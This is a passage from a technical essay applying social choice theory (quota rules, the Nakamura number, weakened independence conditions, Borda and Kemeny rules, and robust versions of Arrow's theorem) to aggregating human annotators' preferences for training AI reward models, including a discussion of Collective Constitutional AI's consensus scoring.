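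A safe quota usually leaves part of the ranking undecided. On the running profile, a quota of 70% leaves the order of A and C open, and the only way to complete the ranking is to put A above C, even though six annotators prefer C to A. More generally, if the binding majorities contain no cycle, we can find a response that no other beats. We put it at the top, remove it, and repeat with the remaining responses until every response has a place.

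### Longer lists of responses

With m responses, the longest possible cycle has m steps, and any one ranking agrees with at most m − 1 of them. At most (m − 1)/m of the annotators therefore support the least supported step. This limit is lower for shorter cycles, so a quota above (m − 1)/m rules out cycles of every length. A quota of (m − 1)/m or less can allow a cycle. For example, if m equal groups of annotators hold rotated versions of one ranking (A, B, C, D, then B, C, D, A, and so on), exactly (m − 1)/m of the annotators support each step.

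*Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) traces the formula behind this bound to Ferejohn and Grether's *On a class of rational social decision procedures* (1974). The table applies the formula to groups of 10 and 1,000 annotators.

| Responses | Quota must exceed | Votes needed out of 10 | Votes needed out of 1,000 | Largest minority of 1,000 that loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 7 | 667 | 333 |
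| 5 | 80% | 9 | 801 | 199 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 901 | 99 |
| 100 | 99% | 10 | 991 | 9 |

A prompt has a practically endless number of possible responses, so the majority needed to rule out contradictions approaches 100%, and only ordinary unanimity works for any number of responses. A developer who samples four responses to each prompt can make any majority above 75% binding among them without contradiction. But a reward model must also score other responses, and majorities that are consistent within every set of four can still form a cycle among five.

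These limits are for the worst-case profile, and actual annotators' preferences may be far from it. The Scottish ward with five candidates had no majority cycle, so even a bare majority could have been binding there. But the developer has to choose the quota before seeing the preferences.

### The Nakamura number

A quota is one way to decide which groups of annotators can bind the aggregate. A developer might instead give experts extra votes or require some support from each of several countries. In 1979 the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura showed that, for any such rule, a single number determines how many alternatives the rule can allow before its results can contradict each other.

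A group is winning if the aggregate must follow it whenever its members agree on how to rank a pair of options. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning groups that have no member in common. With a quota of seven out of ten annotators, each winning group leaves out at most three. Three groups leave out at most nine, so at least one annotator belongs to all of them. Four groups can leave out everybody, so the Nakamura number is 4. For a quota of k out of n people, it is n/(n − k), rounded up. A quota of six out of ten gives 3, eight gives 5, and nine gives 10. If all ten must agree, the number is infinite, because every annotator belongs to the only winning group.

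A cycle through three responses needs three winning groups, one for each step. Anyone in all three groups would have a cyclic preference, which we have assumed nobody has. So if any three winning groups share a member, a cycle of three is impossible. The same holds for longer cycles.

*Computability of simple games* (2007) gives the construction that proves the converse. Suppose no annotator belongs to every group in a set of winning groups, and match each group with one step of a cycle. We can then give each annotator a ranking that follows the cycle except at the step of a group they don't belong to. The members of each group all agree on its step, so the aggregate must follow the whole cycle.

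According to Nakamura's theorem, as stated in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011), a rule leaves some alternative unbeaten on every profile exactly when the number of alternatives is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. The number of alternatives must be finite even if the rule requires everyone's agreement. With an endless list of responses, all the annotators might agree that each response is worse than the next, so every response is beaten.

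The number is harder to find when votes have unequal weights. Freixas and Kurz show that a quota above (m − 1)/m of the total weight still prevents cycles, though a lower quota may be enough if the weights don't divide evenly. They also prove that deciding whether the number is 2 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every set of weights.

### Preferences with some structure

Annotators' preferences over an infinite set of responses are probably not arbitrary. Suppose each response is a point in a space with d dimensions, such as length and formality. Suppose also that the set of responses is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members, and compact, which here means that it is bounded and includes its edges. Finally, suppose that preferences are continuous and also convex, meaning that someone who prefers both x and y to z also prefers any blend of x and y to z. Greenberg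 (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that under these conditions there is always an unbeaten response if and only if the quota exceeds d/(d + 1).

In one dimension, any quota above one half is enough, because no other response can attract more than half of the annotators away from the median annotator's favourite. In two dimensions, the quota must exceed 2/3. Suppose three equal camps sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each wants a response as close as possible to its own corner. If a response is not on a given side, moving it straight towards that side brings it closer to both corners on that side. No point lies on all three sides, so two of the three camps can always agree on an improvement.

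The limit now depends on the number of dimensions instead of the number of responses. It is about 91% for 10 dimensions and 99% for 100, so the theorem helps only if annotators care about few features. The theorem also assumes that any blend of two responses is a possible response, which may not be true of text.

Greenberg's condition guarantees an unbeaten alternative, but not a ranking. For example, if four responses lie at the corners of a square, no corner is a blend of the other three, so convexity allows an annotator to rank them in any order. Four equal camps with rotated rankings then produce a cycle in which 75% of annotators prefer each response to the next. A quota of 70% is above the two-dimensional limit, so some response in the square is unbeaten, but the four corners still form a binding cycle. With enough points around a circle, we can construct such a cycle for any quota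 below 100%. The condition therefore helps a developer who needs one acceptable response, but not one who needs a reward function that respects every binding majority.

### Accepting a less consistent output

We could instead keep independence and ordinary unanimity, and require less consistency. Suppose the aggregate ranks one response above another when at least seven of the ten annotators prefer it, and otherwise ties them. This rule satisfies both conditions. On the running profile, it places A above B and B above C, but ties A with C. The result contains no cycle, but it isn't a ranking, because a ranking would have to place A above C.

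Consistency has three main grades. Full transitivity applies to ties as well as strict preferences, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Quasi-transitivity requires only strict preferences to be transitive. Acyclicity requires only that strict preferences never form a cycle. The seven-out-of-ten rule is acyclic for three responses but not quasi-transitive.

The table shows what each grade implies for a rule that accepts every profile from a finite group and satisfies unanimity and independence. It also includes semiorders, which fall between full transitivity and quasi-transitivity.

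| Consistency of the output | Further conditions | Who must have power |
|---|---|---|
| Full transitivity | At least three alternatives | A dictator |
| Semiorder | At least four alternatives | A dictator |
| Quasi-transitivity | At least three alternatives | An oligarchy |
| Acyclicity | At least three alternatives and four people; positive responsiveness | Someone with a veto on every pair |
| Acyclicity | More alternatives than people | Someone with a veto on at least a critical number of pairs |

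The oligarchy result comes from Gibbard's *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), which dates from 1969. Frederic Schick had proposed escaping Arrow's theorem by no longer requiring ties to be transitive. Gibbard proved in response that exactly one group then decides every pair on which its members agree, and that any disagreement among them produces a tie. Each member can therefore veto any strict preference.

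The proof of Arrow's theorem shows where the oligarchy comes from. When the aggregate tied C with A, full transitivity put C above B, so three of the seven decisive annotators prevailed against everyone else. Quasi-transitivity does not allow that step, so the decisive group can stop shrinking before it reaches one person. But a tie between A and C also means that the four annotators who prefer A have stopped the other six from getting C ranked above A. When the decisive group can shrink no further, every member has this power to block.

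If the developer wants to treat annotators alike, the oligarchy must include all of them. The aggregate then ranks one response above another only when everyone agrees. On the running profile it ties all three responses, so a model would have nothing to learn from it.

Blair and Pollak showed in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that requiring slightly more than quasi-transitivity again implies a dictator. They considered semiorders, which arise if a developer treats two responses as tied unless their rewards differ by more than a fixed margin. Suppose two annotators with vetoes both rank A above B and B above C, but one puts a fourth response, D, first and the other puts it last. D must then tie with the other three. No set of rewards can produce this result, because A's reward exceeds C's by more than twice the margin, and D's cannot be within one margin of both.

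An acyclic rule need not give anyone a veto, as the seven-out-of-ten rule shows for three responses. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that someone must have a veto if the rule is also positively responsive, meaning that a tie becomes a strict preference for an alternative as soon as one person shifts in its favour. The seven-out-of-ten rule is not positively responsive, because a five-to-five tie remains a tie when one annotator changes sides.

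A large number of alternatives also creates vetoes. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) proved that when there are more alternatives than people, somebody can veto at least a critical number of pairs of alternatives. That number depends on how many alternatives and people there are.

Suppose ten annotators rank ten responses placed in a ring. Each annotator ranks every response above the next one except at a single step, which is different for each annotator, so every step has nine supporters and one opponent. If the aggregate sided with the nine every time, it would contain a cycle. At least one annotator must therefore be able to block a step that everyone else supports.

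In a ring of 100 responses, at least one of the ten annotators must be able to block at least 91 of the 100 steps. Otherwise, each annotator would have at least ten steps they could not block. We could then have each annotator oppose a different step that they could not block, and have all ten agree on the other 90. No step would be blocked, so the cycle would return.

*Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) considers vetoes held by groups, so its result applies even when there are more annotators than responses to each prompt, as is often the case in annotation projects. If 1,000 annotators are split into ten groups of 100, and each group opposes a different step in a cycle of ten responses, at least one group must be able to block the other 900 to prevent the cycle. This is the same 90% limit that applies to quotas with ten responses, so quotas and vetoes are closely related. *Acyclic social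 choice from finite sets* (Banks, 1995) makes the connection formal by deriving an earlier theorem about vetoers from conditions like Nakamura's.

### Requiring agreement across groups

A quota below 100% allows a sufficiently large majority to overrule even a united minority. A developer might therefore want to require support within each group of like-minded people instead of counting everyone together. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Collective Constitutional AI*, when they trained a model on principles from the public. Most of them worked at the Collective Intelligence Project or Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

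They recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform for deliberation. Polis uses the votes to sort participants into opinion groups. Each proposal s then receives a group-aware consensus score, which Huang and colleagues take from Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues' *Polis* (2021):

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g.

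P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with s. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the estimate as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), so a group with no votes counts as 1/2. A proposal with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores about 0.72, while one with 100% support in one group and 10% in the other scores only about 0.10.

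Participants fell into two groups. The 275 proposals that remained after moderation had a median score of 0.70, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Since the score is the product of the two groups' estimated probabilities of agreement, and neither can exceed 1, every proposal they kept had an estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in both groups. If support was equal in the two groups, it had to reach about 85%. The same cut-off would be stricter with five groups, where equal support would have to reach about 94% in each.

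The researchers chose 95 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing list of principles, so that the two lists would be comparable. The cut-off therefore does not reflect a judgement about how much agreement should be binding. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly accurate because a proposal with a large overall majority can fail if the smaller group opposes it.

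The model trained on the public's principles had lower bias scores than a model trained on Anthropic's list on all nine social dimensions tested, and about the same scores in language and mathematics. The researchers did not train a third model on proposals chosen by simple majority, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the consensus score was a good way to choose the principles. They also included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Broad support for two principles doesn't settle which should prevail when they call for different responses.

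### Who belongs to which group?

The score depends heavily on how the platform divides people into groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), which examines 119 Polis conversations, reports that the software tries group counts from two up to a limit that rises with the number of participants. For ten participants the limit is two, so Polis would have to combine two of the three camps in the running example.

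Suppose the annotators vote on three statements, "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". The table shows each statement's score under each way of combining two camps, without the adjustment for small numbers.

| Camps combined into one group | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C with C, A, B | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| A, B, C with B, C, A | 0.57 | 0 | 0.43 |
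| B, C, A with C, A, B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two statements with positive scores in each row determine a ranking: B, C, A in the top row; C, A, B in the middle row; and A, B, C in the bottom row. The annotators' preferences are the same in all three rows, so which response comes first depends only on the grouping. If the platform treated the three camps as separate groups, every statement would score 0.

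Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups. They also show that when groups differ in size, multiplying their approval probabilities can give a higher score to less even support. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 60% of each group approves, the score is 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve, which is 43% of the larger group and all of the smaller one, the score rises to 0.43. Another platform, Remesh, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it scores the even split higher.

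Collective Constitutional AI seems to be the last published use of the consensus score in training. Blair and colleagues study the score itself without training a model on it. One of their alternatives, pairwise disagreement, uses each statement to split participants into those who agree with it and those who don't. For each split, it calculates the share of all participants who are on one side and approve the statement being scored, multiplies this by the same share for the other side, and multiplies the result by four. The statement's score is the average over all the splits.

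In the running example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than C" each score 0.32, and "C is better than A" scores 0.24. The two highest scores now give the ranking A, B, C, and the developer doesn't have to decide which camps belong together.

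## Does weakening independence a little make fair rules possible?

The quota rules kept independence and gave up a complete ranking. But a reward function always ranks the responses, so a developer may prefer to keep the ranking and let the rule use more information, such as where the annotators place C when it orders A and B. Which extra information the rule may use matters a great deal, because Campbell and Kelly found that small relaxations of independence make many rules possible, but Baigent's relaxation leaves one annotator with a veto.

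### Larger sets of responses

A weaker version of Arrow's condition, k-ary independence, applies to sets of k responses. If each annotator ranks the k responses in the same order in two profiles, the aggregate must also rank them the same way in both. With k = 2, this is Arrow's condition. If k equals m, the total number of responses, every rule satisfies it, because the two profiles are then identical. Values of k between 2 and m look like a compromise.

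J. H. Blau proved in 1971 that they gain nothing. Kruger and Sanver, in *Restricting the domain allows for weaker independence*, give a short version of his argument, which we can follow with four responses and k = 3. Suppose an annotator ranks A, C, B, D in one profile and D, A, B, C in another, so A is above B in both. We can get from the first ranking to the second in two steps:

- Move D to the top, which gives D, A, C, B. The annotator's order of A, B and C hasn't changed, so the aggregate must keep its order of A and B.
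- Move C to the bottom, which gives D, A, B, C. The annotator's order of A, B and D hasn't changed, so the aggregate must again keep its order of A and B.

Repeating this for each annotator shows that the aggregate's order of A and B depends only on how the annotators order A and B, which is Arrow's condition. With more responses, repeating the same steps lowers k by one each time until it reaches 2.

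The argument assumes that an annotator could hold the intermediate ranking D, A, C, B, so it may fail if the possible rankings are limited. Kruger and Sanver give six rankings of four alternatives in which every three alternatives appear in all six possible orders, so Arrow's theorem still applies. But the order of any three alternatives also determines the position of the fourth. Two profiles that agree on three alternatives are therefore identical, and every rule, including Borda, satisfies the condition for k = 3. Kruger and Sanver find this unsatisfying because the condition no longer excludes any rule.

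Kruger and Sanver's other example uses 14 rankings of five alternatives, labeled A to E. Half of the rankings place A above E and B above D, and the other half reverse both pairs. The rule selects the half with more annotators and decides each pair of alternatives by majority vote among them. Within either half, the majorities never form a cycle. Any four of the five alternatives include both A and E or both B and D, so an annotator who keeps the same order of four alternatives also stays in the same half. The rule therefore satisfies the condition for k = 4, which does exclude some rules here. It also satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, although Arrow's theorem applies to these 14 rankings. However, the rule ignores everyone in the half with fewer annotators, and Kruger and Sanver say they more or less designed the rankings to provide an example.

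### Ignoring a single response

Campbell and Kelly weakened the condition further. Under their version, a rule can order a pair using the annotators' rankings of any set of responses, provided that the set leaves out at least one response. Coban and Sanver explain in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence* that this does allow rules that satisfy unanimity and have no dictator. Campbell and Kelly call their examples gateau rules.

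But gateau rules do not treat the responses alike. A rule is neutral if relabelling the responses relabels the result in the same way, and anonymous if exchanging the annotators' rankings makes no difference. Suppose that under a neutral rule, the order of A and B does not depend on where annotators rank D. By neutrality, the order of any pair does not depend on where they rank any third response. We can then move all the other responses, one at a time, without affecting the order of A and B. Only the annotators' preferences between A and B matter, so the rule satisfies Arrow's condition and, given unanimity, has a dictator.

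Coban and Sanver report that Campbell and Kelly reached this kind of result in 2007 from an extremely weak version of the condition. This implies that if a rule satisfies unanimity and treats annotators alike and responses alike, then for any two responses and any third, there is some profile in which moving the third changes how the rule orders the two. With 100 sampled responses, the order of any two can depend on each of the other 98.

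The collapse may be specific to rankings. Mintz-Woo (2010), in *Independence Weakening in Judgment Aggregation*, found that when people vote on logically connected statements, similar weakenings of independence do not generally bring back full independence.

### Ties but no reversals

Baigent's condition lets a rule use any information to create or break a tie between two responses, but not to reverse their order. Baigent (1987) points out in *Twitching Weak Dictators* that the condition still excludes the Borda rule, which reversed A and C in our earlier example after four annotators moved B.

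His proof follows the one for Arrow's theorem, except that the shrinking group can only stop the aggregate from contradicting it. He concluded that a unanimous rule for three or more alternatives has a vetoer. Campbell and Kelly later showed that this holds for four or more alternatives but has exceptions with exactly three.

One exception is easy to construct if the number of annotators is odd, so that no majority vote can tie. The rule follows the majorities if they form a ranking and ties all three responses if they form a cycle. It satisfies Baigent's condition because it either ranks each pair by majority or ties it. It also gives no annotator a veto and satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, then everyone who prefers B to C also prefers A to C, so the majorities cannot form a cycle.

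This rule can fail when there are four responses. Suppose all ten annotators in the running example rank a new response D immediately below A. Majorities now prefer A to D, D to B, B to C, and C to A. The four responses form a cycle, so the rule ties them all, even though every annotator prefers A to D.

With four or more responses, the aggregate can put one response above another only if the vetoer does too. So if the aggregate is a ranking and the vetoer has no ties, the aggregate must be the vetoer's own ranking, perhaps with some neighbouring responses tied. The other nine annotators can then influence only which responses tie.

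Coban and Sanver found that many more rules are possible if we also weaken unanimity, so that when everyone prefers A to D, the rule may tie them but may not rank D above A. We can then take majority votes and turn every cycle into a tie. This works for any number of responses, and it treats annotators alike and responses alike. In the running example, though, it ties A, B and C, and with D added it ties all four. Coban and Sanver acknowledge this drawback, and they leave open which rule without a dictator imposes the fewest ties.

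In *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, Holliday and Kelley (2021) are more optimistic about a condition that is weaker than Arrow's but stronger than Baigent's. Any rule that satisfies it also satisfies Baigent's, so a unanimous rule that ranks four or more responses would still have a vetoer. To avoid a vetoer, a developer would also have to accept less than a full ranking.

### Counting the responses in between

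Maskin's modified independence lets the aggregate order of two responses depend on how many other responses each annotator ranks between them. If every annotator orders x and y the same way in two profiles, with the same number of responses between them, then the aggregate must order x and y the same way in both profiles.

The Borda rule satisfies this condition because an annotator's contribution to x's lead over y depends only on which of the two they prefer and how many places apart they rank them. The four annotators who changed their ranking from A, B, C to B, A, C moved B out from between A and C, so the condition allows the aggregate to reverse A and C.

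Plurality voting does not satisfy it. In the running profile, A has four first places and C has three. Suppose the three annotators who rank B, C, A move B to the bottom, which gives C, A, B. They still rank C immediately above A, so the condition requires A and C to stay in the same order. But C now has six first places and overtakes A. B had been splitting the vote with C, and preventing this is a common argument for Arrow's condition. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) shows that runoff and instant-runoff voting fail in much the same way.

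Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies modified independence and six other conditions. For each condition, the last column of the table gives a rule that fails only that condition.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails only this |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule returns a ranking for every profile | Pairwise majority |
| Modified independence | Only the order of the pair and the number of responses in between matter | Instant runoff |
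| Anonymity | Exchanging annotators' rankings changes nothing | Borda with extra weight for some annotators |
| Neutrality | Relabelling the responses relabels the result | Borda with bonus points for one response |
| Positive responsiveness | If annotators shift towards x over y, x does not fall relative to y, and a tie becomes a win for x | Tying all responses |
| Ranking consistency | If separate groups each produce the same ranking without ties, its top response stays on top when the groups merge | A specially built rule for three responses |
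| Continuity | As the annotators' shares change gradually, a pair cannot reverse without first tying | Borda, altered on one profile where two scores are equal |

Unanimity and non-dictatorship follow from the other conditions. Apart from modified independence, those conditions are mild enough that nearly all standard voting rules satisfy them, so the result depends mostly on that one.

### Why the answer is Borda

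Maskin's illustration uses the same three rankings as the running example: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. He assumes a continuum of people, so the group holding each ranking can be any share of the total.

Suppose first that the camps are equal and that the aggregate puts A above B. If we relabel A as B, B as C and C as A, we get the same three camps. Neutrality requires B above C, and a second relabelling requires C above A. Anonymity makes all three results apply to the same profile, so they form a cycle, which a ranking can't contain. We get a similar contradiction if B is above A, so A and B must tie.

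Now let the shares vary. The camps that rank A, B, C and C, A, B both put A immediately above B, so under modified independence only the share of the third camp, which ranks B, C, A, affects the order of A and B. They tie if that share is one third. By positive responsiveness, A comes first if the share is smaller and B comes first if it is larger. The Borda count gives the same result, since each person in the third camp gives B a lead of two points and everyone else gives A a lead of one.

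In the running example, the 30% of annotators who rank B, C, A are the only ones who prefer B to A, so A must rank above B. By the same reasoning, B must rank above C, because only the 30% who rank C, A, B prefer C to B. Only the 40% who rank A, B, C prefer A to C, but they exceed one third, so A must rank above C. The conditions require the aggregate to overrule the 60% of annotators who prefer C to A.

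For profiles with other rankings, Maskin shows that whenever two responses have equal Borda scores, the profile can be split into symmetrical parts in which those responses must tie. He then uses ranking consistency and continuity to recombine the parts.

Annotator pools are finite, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by replacing continuity with a condition that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in preferences. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves another finite version, in which unanimity leaves only the Borda rule. More rules are possible with three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs some that satisfy modified independence and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda.

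If annotators could hold only the three rankings in the running example, Borda would satisfy even Arrow's original independence condition. Anyone who prefers A to B would rank them one place apart, and anyone who prefers B to A would rank them two places apart, so the order of the pair would determine the gap. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) identifies the general class of restricted domains where this happens.

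However, Borda can reject the option that a majority ranks first, which can be hard to defend to that majority. After the three annotators in the plurality example move B to the bottom, six of the ten rank C first. Borda gives A 14 points, C 12 and B 4, so A still wins.

### Does a gap in rank measure intensity?

Maskin defends modified independence by arguing that rankings contain some evidence of how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose an annotator's utilities for the three responses are 10, 9 and 0, but we don't know which response has which utility. If B ranks between A and C, then A and C are 10 apart. If B ranks above both, they are 9 apart, and if it ranks below both, they are 1 apart. For any three different utilities, the gap between A and C is widest when B is between them. So if nothing distinguishes the responses in advance (an assumption called exchangeability), we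 should expect a stronger preference between A and C when B separates them. Maskin shows that rankings alone support no other inference about intensity, and that his condition relaxes Arrow's independence condition just enough to allow this inference to be used.

A critic could reply that rank is a poor measure of intensity. An annotator may find A and C almost equally good and still rank B between them, while another may think C is dangerous and rank it immediately below A. The gaps also depend on which responses the developer happens to include. Suppose the language model generates several near-copies of B and everyone ranks them next to each other. With k versions of B, the Borda rule gives A a lead over C of

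4(k + 1) − 6 points.

No voter changes their preference between A and C, but A trails C by two points without B, leads by two with one version of B, and leads by 18 with five versions.

Maskin replies, in part, that there is nothing better to use. We can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but we have no similar test for how much they prefer it. Choices between lotteries reveal attitudes to risk, which differ from intensity of preference. And if a rule used people's reported utilities, they would have a reason to exaggerate even with only two alternatives. As for the set of alternatives, he argues that society chooses the rule before it knows which alternatives will arise, so exchangeability is reasonable even if the alternatives in a particular case turn out to be very different.

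This seems to me a fairly good answer for responses sampled from one model, because nothing distinguishes them before anyone has read them. But it only justifies an inference about averages, and doesn't explain why one annotator with a gap of two places should exactly cancel two annotators with gaps of one, as under Borda. Maskin says that none of his axioms contains a comparison between people, and that this equivalence follows from imposing them together. It is also hard to maintain that nothing distinguishes the responses once a developer knows that five of them are near-copies.

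### Local independence and the Kemeny rule

Arrow's independence condition keeps the set of responses fixed, but adding near-copies changes it. Man and Takayama (2012), in *A Unifying Impossibility Theorem*, prove that if a rule satisfies Arrow's condition, stays consistent when alternatives are removed, and respects a form of unanimity, then it is a serial dictatorship, in which one person chooses, a second person breaks the first one's ties, and so on.

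H. Peyton Young and A. Levenglick proposed local independence, which requires consistency only for some removals. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* gives several equivalent definitions. One is that removing the first-placed or last-placed response must not change the order of the others. Another is that each response must beat the one directly below it when only those two remain.

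The Kemeny rule satisfies local independence. For each possible ranking, it counts the annotators who disagree with the order of each pair and adds up these counts. It then chooses the ranking with the smallest total. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts three annotators about A and B, three about B and C, and six about A and C, so its total is 12.

| Ranking | Total disagreements |
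|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 |
| B, C, A | 14 |
| C, A, B | 14 |
| A, C, B | 16 |
| B, A, C | 16 |
| C, B, A | 18 |

The Kemeny ranking is therefore A, B, C. If we remove B, C beats A six to four, but local independence allows this because A and C are not next to each other in that ranking.

The rule always satisfies the condition for neighbours. If a majority preferred the lower of two neighbouring responses, swapping them would reduce the number of disagreements about that pair without affecting any other pair, so the original ranking could not have had the smallest total.

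With three responses, the Kemeny rule is the rule that achieved the frontier point (2/3, 2/3) for σ_IIA and σ_U, except for ties. Local independence covers only two of the m possible removals, so the guaranteed σ_IIA falls as lists get longer, to just 0.2 with ten responses.

Borda violates local independence. In an earlier profile, it ranked the alternatives A, B, C although six annotators preferred B to A, so removing last-placed C would reverse the top two. More generally, according to Electowiki, any rule that satisfies local independence and decides between two alternatives by majority vote must rank a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

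The Kemeny rule fails modified independence. When the three annotators move B from the top to the bottom, C becomes the Condorcet winner, so the Kemeny ranking changes from A, B, C to C, A, B. This reverses A and C, although every annotator still ranks them in the same order and the same distance apart. Maskin's conditions together leave only Borda, which fails local independence, so a developer has to choose between the two relaxations.

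The table assumes that the rule satisfies unanimity, accepts every profile and returns a ranking, possibly with ties.

| Relaxation of independence | Rules it admits | What it still excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of k responses, with k below m | Dictatorships only | Every rule without a dictator |
| Ignoring at least one response for each pair | Gateau rules, among others | Rules that treat both annotators and responses alike |
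| Ties but no reversals, three responses | Majority voting with cycles turned into ties, among others | Borda |
| Ties but no reversals, four or more responses | One annotator's ranking, with some neighbours tied | Every rule without a vetoer |
| Modified independence, with Maskin's other conditions | Borda | Plurality, instant runoff, Kemeny |
| Local independence, with majority voting for two responses | Kemeny and ranked pairs, among others | Borda and any other rule that can pass over a Condorcet winner |

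## How close to Arrow's conditions can a rule come on most profiles?

The Borda and Kemeny rules violate Arrow's independence condition by design. A developer could instead aim to satisfy all of Arrow's conditions and accept a rule that breaks one of them very rarely. Pairwise majority voting, for example, fails only transitivity, because it sometimes returns a cycle. Few developers would mind if that happened on one profile in a billion.

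Arrow's theorem alone doesn't rule out a rule that satisfies his conditions on most profiles. It guarantees a failure on at least one of the 6^n profiles that n annotators can produce for three responses, which with 100 annotators is one in about 6.5 × 10^77. But since 2002, mathematicians have proved robust versions of the theorem, which show that a rule that almost satisfies the conditions must be almost as bad as the rules that fully satisfy them.

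### Measuring the distance between rules

Most of these results assume that each annotator independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. All profiles are then equally likely too. The distance between two rules F and G is the share of profiles on which they return different results:

D(F, G) = P[F(profile) ≠ G(profile)].

Wilson's theorem partly describes the rules that satisfy independence and never return a cycle, and *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel, 2009) gives the complete list for rankings without ties. With three responses, such a rule copies or reverses one annotator's ranking, or always puts a particular response first or last. (A rule that always returns the same ranking is an extreme case of the second kind.) We call all of these rules degenerate.

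To see why other rules produce cycles, we record each annotator's ranking as answers to three questions: whether they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. We write +1 for yes and −1 for no. Nobody with a consistent ranking gives three identical answers, and the other six combinations correspond to the six possible rankings. A rule that satisfies independence decides each question from the annotators' answers to that question alone. The result is a cycle exactly when the three collective answers are identical.

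Suppose one annotator, Ann, can sometimes change the result on the first question, and another, Bob, can sometimes change it on the second. Mossel's proof fixes everyone else's answers to the first question so that Ann decides it, and everyone else's answers to the second so that Bob decides it. On the third question, Ann gives the opposite of her second answer, and everyone else gives the opposite of their first. Whatever Ann then answers to the first question and Bob to the second, nobody has a cyclic preference and the third result stays the same. Ann and Bob can therefore choose those two answers so that all three results match, which makes a cycle. If the results of two or more questions can vary, a rule avoids such cycles only if a single annotator controls all of those questions. If only one result can vary, the annotators can share the decision, as when C always comes last and a majority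 vote settles A against B.

### Rules that treat the responses alike

Gil Kalai proved the first robust version of Arrow's theorem in 2002, for neutral rules and three alternatives. If such a rule satisfies independence and returns a cycle with probability below ε, its distance from a dictatorship is less than Kε, where the constant K doesn't depend on the number of annotators. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives the argument, which uses Fourier analysis.

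For three answers a, b and c, each +1 or −1, the expression (1 + ab + bc + ca)/4 equals 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. A neutral rule uses the same function f for each question. If x and y are the annotators' answers to two of the questions, then

P(cycle) = (1 + 3E[f(x)f(y)]) / 4.

We can write any such f as a weighted sum of products of the annotators' answers, with one coefficient for each group of annotators. For example, majority voting among three annotators is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The squares of the coefficients add up to 1.

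An annotator's answers to two of the questions differ in four of the six rankings, so their product averages −1/3. For a product over s annotators, the average is (−1/3)^s. Terms with a single annotator therefore do the most to reduce the chance of a cycle. If W is the sum of the squared coefficients on those terms, the formula gives

P(cycle) ≥ (2/9)(1 − W).

A dictatorship has W = 1. Majority voting among three annotators has W = 3/4, so the bound is 1/18. This is also the exact chance of a cycle, since 12 of the 216 profiles give one. To keep that chance below 1%, a neutral rule needs W above 0.955. A theorem by Friedgut, Kalai and Naor shows that a rule with W close to 1 either nearly always gives the same answer as one particular annotator or nearly always gives the opposite answer.

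Majority voting stays far from this. Its W is 67% for nine annotators and approaches 64% as the pool grows. The chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three annotators and 7.8% with nine, and it approaches

1 − 3 arccos(−1/3) / (2π) ≈ 8.77%.

Guilbaud calculated this limit in 1952. It is about the best a rule can do without giving anyone special power. Mossel reports that majority voting minimises the chance of a cycle among rules in which no annotator has much influence and both orders of any pair are equally likely to win.

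### Rules that favour some responses

Kalai's argument works only if each order of a pair wins half the time. Without this condition, a rule that nearly always puts one response last can avoid most cycles without being close to a dictatorship, so a general theorem has to measure a rule's distance from all the degenerate rules.

Mossel proved such a theorem. If a rule for three alternatives satisfies independence and returns a cycle with probability below

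δ = exp(−C/ε²¹),

then it is within ε of a degenerate rule. C is a fixed constant, and δ doesn't depend on the number of annotators. A developer therefore can't make cycles arbitrarily rare by recruiting more people, unless the rule also gets closer to a degenerate one.

The proof turns the argument about Ann and Bob into one about probabilities. An annotator's influence on a pair is the chance that changing their answer changes the result. Mossel shows that if two annotators each have substantial influence on a different pair, then on a substantial share of profiles both can change the result for their pair. On those profiles, their own rankings complete a cycle at least one time in 36. If nobody has much influence, the rule behaves enough like a threshold vote that the central limit theorem gives the chance of a cycle. In the remaining case, one annotator dominates, and the rule either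 returns cycles fairly often or is close to a dictatorship.

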